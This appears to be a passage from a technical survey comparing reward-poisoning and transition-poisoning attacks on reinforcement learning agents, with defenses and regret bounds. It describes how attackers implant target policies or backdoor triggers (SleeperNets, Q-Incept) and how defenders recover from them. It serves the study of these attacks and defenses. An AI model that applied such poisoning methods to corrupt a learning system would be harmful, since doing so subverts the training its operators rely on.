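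By the end of training, the attack had succeeded in 95% of these states. Xu and colleagues compared it with two versions of the adaptive reward attack by Zhang and colleagues, which reached 85% and 40%. The better version had the extra ability to freeze the agent's Q-value for a state once the agent had learned the target action there.

This comparison seems to favor transition attacks, but the two attackers had no common budget, and the transition changes could be large. In a second grid, with two goals, the attacker raised the probability that a particular action would leave the agent in place by 0.793. Under the measure from the first section, that is a change of about 1.6 out of a possible 2. The agent went to the attacker's preferred goal partly because some of its moves now rarely worked.

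An attack that Xu and colleagues trained against one kind of learner also worked against others, with success rates above 80% within 3,000 steps. When the attacker could only watch the agent's behavior, the attack took longer but was eventually as successful. Attacks trained against Q-learning transferred best, which Xu and colleagues attribute partly to how much Q-learning explores.

*Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, 2023) describes a later version that was tested on deep agents. In this "double-black-box" attack, the attacker knows neither the agent's learning algorithm nor the environment's transition probabilities, and can only adjust physical settings of the training environment. It must first infer what it needs to know about the agent and the environment, and then learns how to attack.

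Xu reports that this attack works against tabular and deep agents, and in both grids and environments with continuous states. The deep agents learned to play LunarLander with PPO or DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. These results suggest that an attacker can poison a deep agent through its environment without knowing much about the agent or the environment. But LunarLander is a simple task, and changing the physics of a whole simulation may affect many transitions at once.

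### Falsifying states, actions or rewards

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, by Yanchao Sun and colleagues, compares several kinds of poisoning within one framework. The attacker intercepts the data from each round of training and can falsify the recorded states, actions or rewards before the agent updates its policy. The attacker doesn't know the environment. In one version it can read the agent's policy, and in another it knows only which learning algorithm the agent uses.

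The attacker can poison only a limited number of rounds, and can change each one only by a limited amount. To choose the rounds, it predicts how much the agent's policy would change with and without the poison, and attacks the rounds where the difference is largest. In the version that minimizes the agent's rewards, the attacker also trains a neural network to estimate how well the agent's policy really performs, and uses that estimate to choose the most harmful changes.

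Sun and colleagues define the "stability radius" of an update as the smallest change to the data that would alter the resulting policy by a given amount. It plays a similar role to the action gap in a small MDP. The stability radius can differ for states, actions and rewards, so a researcher could in principle use it to find which kind of falsification affects a deep agent most.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on four algorithms that adjust the policy directly, including PPO, in five tasks ranging from balancing a pole to controlling simulated robots. Averaged over ten runs, the attack lowered the agents' rewards more than random reward changes did. Random changes sometimes helped the agent learn. In CartPole and LunarLander, the attacker could also make the agent learn to always go right, whether it falsified states, actions or rewards.

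An attacker who could switch between the three kinds of falsification from round to round sometimes did much better than one limited to a single kind. This is consistent with the results on joint attacks in small MDPs, where an extra option never hurts the attacker. But each kind had its own size limit, so these experiments don't show which is most effective for a change of the same size.

Falsifying states also differs from falsifying transitions. Falsifying one state in an episode changes both where the previous action seems to have led and the situation in which the agent seems to have taken its next action. Sun and colleagues never changed the environment's real transition probabilities in these experiments.

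### Comparisons with matched budgets

To find out whether rewards or transitions are easier to poison in deep agents, researchers would need to run both attacks on the same agents, with the same goal and equally strict limits. None of the comparisons described so far does this:

| Comparison | Agents | What is the same | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment changes and reward changes, by Xu and colleagues | Tabular | Task and target behavior | A common budget and deep agents |
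| False states, actions and rewards, by Sun and colleagues | Deep | Framework and learning algorithms | A common measure of size, and changes to transitions alone |
| False next states and false rewards in datasets, by Yang and colleagues | Deep | Share of records corrupted | A common measure of size |
| Q-Incept with and without false actions, by Rathbun and colleagues | Deep | Share of steps poisoned and range of rewards | An attack that changes only transitions |

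The Q-Incept comparison comes closest, but it tests a joint attack against a reward attack. It shows that false actions help an attacker whose rewards have limits, but not how well false actions would work alone or how a reward attack without those limits would compare.

Two attacks that poison the same share of steps don't necessarily have equal budgets. An attacker who poisons 1% of steps can change each reward by 0.1 or by 25, and can replace a next state with a similar one or a completely different one. In a small MDP, the exchange rate between rewards and transitions puts both kinds of change on one scale. That rate depends on the span of the value function, which an experimenter can only estimate for a deep agent, and it doesn't account for the errors a neural network can make in valuing an unfamiliar next state.

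Researchers could instead compare the attacks at equal risk of detection, by letting each attacker make any changes that a given detector would miss. The outcome would depend on the detector. A check for rewards outside the normal range would catch SleeperNets in many tasks but never Q-Incept, while a check for whether each action plausibly leads to the next state might catch Q-Incept but miss SleeperNets.

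The experiments can't show whether deep agents are more sensitive to changes in rewards or in transitions, because there is no matched comparison of the two. Success rates from different papers aren't comparable, since they measure different things. The 100% rate for SleeperNets means that the agent always takes one action when it sees a trigger, whereas the 95% in the hilly grid is the share of chosen states in which the agent has learned the attacker's action. The number of successful attacks of each kind isn't good evidence either, because researchers have tried reward attacks more often.

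## Are corrupted transitions harder to defend against than corrupted rewards?

Corrupted transitions are harder to defend against when the agent is compared with the best policy for the corrupted environment. If an attacker can change the environment in every episode, the agent can still learn well when only the rewards change, but changing transitions can make learning practically impossible. When the agent is judged by its reward in the true environment, the best known guarantees are almost the same for both kinds of corruption.

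How easily an attacker can succeed is a poor guide to how well an agent can defend itself. An attacker who can set any reward can always install a target policy. But if the attacker makes the smallest change that works, it leaves a pattern in the rewards that the agent can use to limit the damage. Reward attacks also don't change how often each policy visits each state, which makes them easy to compute but also gives the defender something to rely on.

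### Working back from poisoned rewards

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) proposes a defense for an agent that plans from a given model. The agent knows the true transition probabilities but sees only the poisoned rewards. The agent assumes that the attacker made the smallest reward change that gives the target policy a margin of ε. It works out which true rewards could have led to the rewards it sees, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case score across them.

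In one example, the agent makes a single choice among seven actions. The attacker wants to make an action with reward 3 look better than every other action by at least 1, although two of the others have rewards of 10 and 9. The smallest attack, measured by the sum of squared changes, raises the 3 to 8 and cuts both the 10 and the 9 to 7.

The agent sees rewards of 7, 7 and 8. This attacker would leave the other two actions exactly 1 behind the best, and the agent can't tell how far either reward was cut. But the smallest attack raises the target's reward by as much as it cuts the others in total, so the three true rewards must also add up to 22. If the agent picks each action with equal probability, it earns 22/3, or about 7.3, on average, whatever the cuts were, compared with 3 without the defense.

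The same reasoning works with many states. The true rewards R must have the form

R = R̂ + Σ α(s,a) · (ψ_{s,a} − ψ_†)

where ψ_† lists the discounted share of time the target policy spends on each state-action pair, and ψ_{s,a} does the same for the neighbor that takes action a in state s. The sum covers the neighbors that are exactly ε behind the target. The agent doesn't know the numbers α(s,a), except that none is negative. It therefore considers only policies whose true score can't fall below their poisoned score for any α, and picks the one with the highest poisoned score. This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

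Banihashem and colleagues test the defense on the four-state chain from the earlier attack experiments, with a reward of −2.5 in s₀:

| Policy | Score under true rewards | Score under poisoned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original best policy | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Attacker's target | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defended policy | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The defended policy differs from the target only in s₂, where it goes left 94% of the time instead of always going right. That recovers about 60% of the score lost to the attack.

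The guarantee depends on what the agent knows about how the attacker measures cost:

| What the agent knows | Guarantee on the true score | Finding the best defense |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Not applicable |
| The attacker minimizes the sum of the changes | Yes | Efficient |
| The attacker minimizes the sum of squared changes | Yes | Efficient |
| The attacker minimizes the largest change | None in some cases | NP-hard |
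| The attacker minimizes some p-norm with finite p | Yes | NP-hard |

The first two measures in the table are p-norms. An attacker who minimizes only the largest change has no reason to keep the others small, so the poisoned rewards may contain little information about the true ones. This is a serious gap because the largest change is the usual measure of an attack on a planning agent.

The agent also has to guess the margin. If it assumes that the margin in the seven-action example is at most 0.5, the two actions that trail by 1 don't look suspicious, and the agent follows the attacker's target. If it allows for too large a margin and nobody has attacked, it may give up reward. If the rewards of 7, 7 and 8 had been genuine, the agent would have lost about 0.7 by defending. An attacker who knows the largest margin the agent allows for can also choose a larger one, though this takes a larger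 change.

Banihashem and colleagues prove in a 2021 preprint of the paper that, even when the defense's assumptions hold, the defended policy can do worse than the attacker's target policy under some true rewards. But the defense guarantees a minimum score, whereas the target policy's true score can be arbitrarily low.

This approach would probably be harder to use against poisoned transitions. The agent needs the true transition probabilities to calculate ψ, and it would have to infer them. The attacker's optimization problem also isn't convex in general, so the possible true probabilities may not have such a simple form.

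### Rewards that no agent can recover

Without assumptions about the corruption, an agent can't recover the true rewards even if it knows every transition probability. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues (2017) prove this for rewards between 0 and 1. They show that no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

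The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 for standing in the shower and 0.3 for baking a cake. In one world, both rewards are genuine. In the other, the true rewards are 0 and 0.7, and a fault turns them into 1 and 0.3. The robot can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Each action has an average true reward of 0.5 across the two worlds, while choosing the best action in each world would average 0.85. The robot therefore loses at least 0.35 per step in at least one world.

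Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent can have nearly the maximum possible regret when it can reach every state and stay there, most states have high rewards, and only two states are corrupt. This is true even of an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. After exploring, it settles on the state that seems best, which may be corrupt.

The problem is that the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. Information from other states can solve this. If at most q states give false information and the agent can learn about a state's reward from more than 2q different states, the majority must be right. With one corrupt state, three sources are enough. A single source that the agent knows to be safe, such as a careful human evaluation in the laboratory, also works. In either case, the agent can learn the true rewards, and its average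 regret tends to zero.

An agent without such data can reduce the risk by choosing at random among many states that appear to have high rewards, a method called quantilization. If one of ten such states is corrupt, the agent picks it 10% of the time, whereas an agent that always chooses the highest reward may pick it every time.

These results don't contradict the defense by Banihashem and colleagues, which works because it assumes a particular kind of attacker. Such an attacker might never produce Everitt and colleagues' mirror-image world.

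### Learning when the rewards keep changing

An attacker can also change an online learner's rewards in every episode. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 result that an agent can keep its regret over T episodes to order √T however the attacker chooses the rewards, as long as the transition probabilities stay fixed, even if the agent doesn't know them in advance. Regret here is the gap between the agent's total reward and that of the best single policy for the rewards the attacker chose.

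This is possible because, with fixed transitions, a policy's expected reward is always the same weighted sum of the individual rewards. In an MDP with ten states and two actions, the agent can compare all 1,024 policies by tracking 20 rewards.

The agent sees rewards only for the actions it takes, so it has to correct for how often it takes them. Suppose it reaches a state and takes a particular action there in 10% of episodes, and the reward is 0.5. It records 0.5/0.1 = 5 in those episodes and 0 in all the others, which gives the correct average of 0.5. If an attacker secretly changes the transitions so that the agent does this in 20% of episodes, the agent still divides by 0.1, and the average becomes 1, twice the true reward. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, give this reliance on corrected estimates as a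 reason why methods designed for changing rewards don't easily extend to corrupted transitions.

### Learning when the transitions keep changing

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that if the attacker can also change the transitions in every episode, any agent's regret can be at least of order

min(√(2^H · T), T)

The proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock. At each step, the agent chooses between two actions and moves to one of two states. One state is on the path to a reward at the end, and the other leads nowhere. The correct action depends on the current state's label and one bit of a secret sequence that never changes, so a single fixed policy opens the lock every time.

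In each episode, the attacker swaps the labels of the two states at random. The agent sees a label but can't tell whether it is still on the path. It learns nothing useful until the last step, when it gets the reward or doesn't, so it has to guess the whole sequence of actions. With 20 steps there are about a million sequences, and the agent's regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes for about the first million episodes. If the labels stayed fixed, the agent could learn which states lead to the reward without trying every sequence.

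The changing transitions cause the difficulty. The position of the reward also changes with the labels, but an agent can cope with that if the transitions are fixed.

Less extreme attacks do less damage. Jin and colleagues measure transition corruption by taking the largest change at any state-action pair in each step and adding these changes up over all steps and episodes to get a total, C_P. Their algorithm has regret of order √T + C_P, however much the rewards change, and it doesn't require C_P as an input.

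*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) studies environments in which an adversary can attack only Λ steps per episode. Its regret bounds grow with the square root of the number of episodes but exponentially with Λ. When the vulnerable steps are consecutive, each extra one multiplies one of the bounds by √(SA), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, that factor is 10, so the agent needs 100 times as many episodes for the same guarantee on average regret per episode. If the agent doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, the regret bound grows with the number of episodes to the power 2/3 instead.

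### Low regret can mean learning the wrong policy

The √T result for changing rewards offers no protection against an attacker with a target policy. In the small example, suppose the attacker cuts the reward for x by 1.9 in each of 10,000 rounds. Picking y is then the best policy under the corrupted rewards, so an agent that always picks y has no regret measured against them. Under the true rewards, its regret is 1.8 per round, or 18,000 in total. Earlier attacks on online learners worked because the learners had low regret in the corrupted environment.

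The same applies to transitions. If the attacker lowers x's chance of reaching H to 0.589 in every round, C_P is zero by Jin and colleagues' definition, because the transitions never vary. The agent learns efficiently and adopts the attacker's policy. The attacker in the combination lock instead keeps the agent from learning anything, which suits an attacker who wants the agent to do badly but not one who wants it to learn a particular policy.

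For a defender, the better benchmark is usually the best policy in the true environment. If C_R is the total reward corruption and C_P is now the total departure from the true transitions, Jin and colleagues report that regret of order

√T + C_P + C_R

is unavoidable, and that an algorithm published by Wei and colleagues in 2022 achieves it. Rewards and transitions enter this bound in the same way. However, it leaves out factors such as the length of an episode, and the earlier bound on values suggests that a unit of transition change can do more harm when episodes are long.

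Lykouris and colleagues were the first to prove that an agent can learn under both kinds of corruption when it sees only the results of its own actions. They count the corrupted episodes, C, without distinguishing false rewards from false transitions. Their benchmark is the best policy for each episode, corrupted or not. This choice adds at most CH to the regret against the true environment's best policy, because the total reward in an episode is at most H.

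Their method runs several learners at once, some on nearly all the data and others on a random sample of episodes. If eight episodes are corrupt, a learner that samples one episode in eight will include about one of them. The learners with smaller samples rule out actions that are very likely bad given their data, and the learners with more data choose from the rest. The regret is of order C√T + C² in the worst case, so the average regret tends to zero only if C grows more slowly than √T. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a bound in which C no longer multiplies √T, and it counts reward and transition corruption separately.

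These bounds can count more corruption than the attacker carries out. In Lykouris and colleagues' model, the attacker decides whether to corrupt an episode before it starts, so the whole episode counts even if the agent never encounters the change. An attacker who waits to see the agent's action may change only the 200 rounds in which the agent picks x, but the poisoned environment is in place for all 10,000 rounds, so C = 10,000 and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

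Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. They study an agent whose rewards and next states depend on the actions of an opponent it can't observe, and compare it with the best result it could guarantee if, in each state, it faced the worst of the policies that the opponent actually used there. They achieve regret of order √T by this measure, while Tian and colleagues had achieved T^(2/3) by a weaker one. After a million episodes, those are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring other factors.

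Liu and colleagues also explain why some earlier methods were slower. Suppose a later state causes no loss for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of the losses is still only 0.01 at the end, so the agent keeps choosing actions that lead to that state. Their algorithm avoids this by comparing many possible tables of future losses, but there can be far too many tables for a computer to check, such as about 10^33 with ten states, two steps and 1,000 episodes.

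The benchmark is also easy to meet when the attacker is powerful. If the attacker in the small example always sends the agent to L, the best result the agent can guarantee is 0, so an agent that earns 0 has no regret.

The table summarizes the main bounds, leaving out factors other than those shown:

| Result | What the attacker can change | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 result cited by Jin and colleagues | Rewards, without limit | Best fixed policy in the corrupted environment | √T |
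| Tian and colleagues | Rewards and transitions, without limit | Best fixed policy in the corrupted environment | At least min(√(2^H · T), T) |
| Jin and colleagues | Rewards without limit, transitions up to C_P | Best fixed policy in the corrupted environment | √T + C_P |
| Lykouris and colleagues | Both, in C episodes | Best policy for each episode | C√T + C² |
| 2022 result cited by Jin and colleagues | Both, up to C_R and C_P | Best policy in the true environment | √T + C_P + C_R |
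| Liu and colleagues | Both, through an opponent's actions | Best guaranteed result against the opponent's policies | √T |

### What repeated visits reveal

An agent can't detect a consistent attack just by returning to the same state. If the attacker always reports a reward of −1.9 for x, the agent has no reason to doubt it. Likewise, if x always leads to H with probability 0.589, more visits only make the agent more confident in that probability.

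The agent needs something to compare its data with to notice either change, such as clean records from before the attack. Given that, a corrupted reward is often easier to spot than a corrupted transition. The true reward for x is always 0, so a single reward of −1.9 is enough to reveal the attack. A single move to L isn't enough, because x leads there 20% of the time anyway. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the attack, the agent needs about 50 visits to tell a probability of 0.589 from 0.8, and about 18,000 to tell 0.79 from 0.8. A successful attack on x also makes the agent choose x less often, so the evidence builds up slowly.

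Rewards lose this advantage if they are noisy. If the reward for x had a standard deviation of 10, the agent would need about 300 visits to detect a cut of 1.9 with the same reliability.

An attacker who corrupts only some visits leaves more evidence than one who corrupts them all. If the reward for x is sometimes 0 and sometimes −1.9, the agent can see that it varies. Corrupted transitions are harder to notice this way because next states vary anyway, although falsified records may contradict the records that follow.

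Jin and colleagues' agent allows for false transitions rather than trying to identify them. It widens the range of transition probabilities it considers possible by an amount proportional to C_P/m, where m is the number of visits to the state-action pair. A fixed amount of corruption therefore matters less as the agent gathers more data. But the agent needs more visits before it can rule out a bad action, and it must either know C_P or use an additional procedure that doesn't require it.

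### Computing the best defense

McMahan and colleagues study an attacker who interferes while the victim follows a fixed policy. They show that the attacker's problem is itself an MDP. The attacker's state records what has happened so far in the current time step, and its actions are the changes it can make without being noticed. If there are finitely many possible rewards, the attacker can compute its best attack in polynomial time with standard planning methods, whether it changes states, observations, actions or rewards.

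The victim has a harder problem than the attacker, because it must choose a policy that does well against the attacker's best response. In general, even finding an approximately optimal defense is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from attacks on the victim's observations, which force it to plan without knowing which state it is in.

A victim that always sees the true state can defend efficiently against attacks on rewards, actions and the environment's state, provided that training or deployment has a fixed number of steps and there are finitely many possible rewards. The victim works backward from the last step. At each step, it works out the attacker's best response to each action, then picks the best action given those responses. Changing the environment's state has the same effect as changing the next state after an action, so under these conditions neither reward attacks nor transition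 attacks are computationally hard to defend against.

This result is less reassuring for rewards than for transitions. The victim maximizes the rewards it receives after the attack, including false ones, so it could count a large false reward as a success. Changes to states and actions affect what really happens, so under those attacks the victim's objective matches what a defender would want.

McMahan and colleagues illustrate the defense in a 10 by 10 grid where the agent has 20 steps to reach a goal without entering lava. The attacker can interfere only in two corners of the grid. Without an attack, the agent earns 3. The best attack on its observations reduces this to −100, on the environment's state to 0, and on its actions to −160. The defended agent still earns 3 under the strongest attack because it can take an equally good path between the two corners. McMahan and colleagues don't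 report a score for an attack on rewards.
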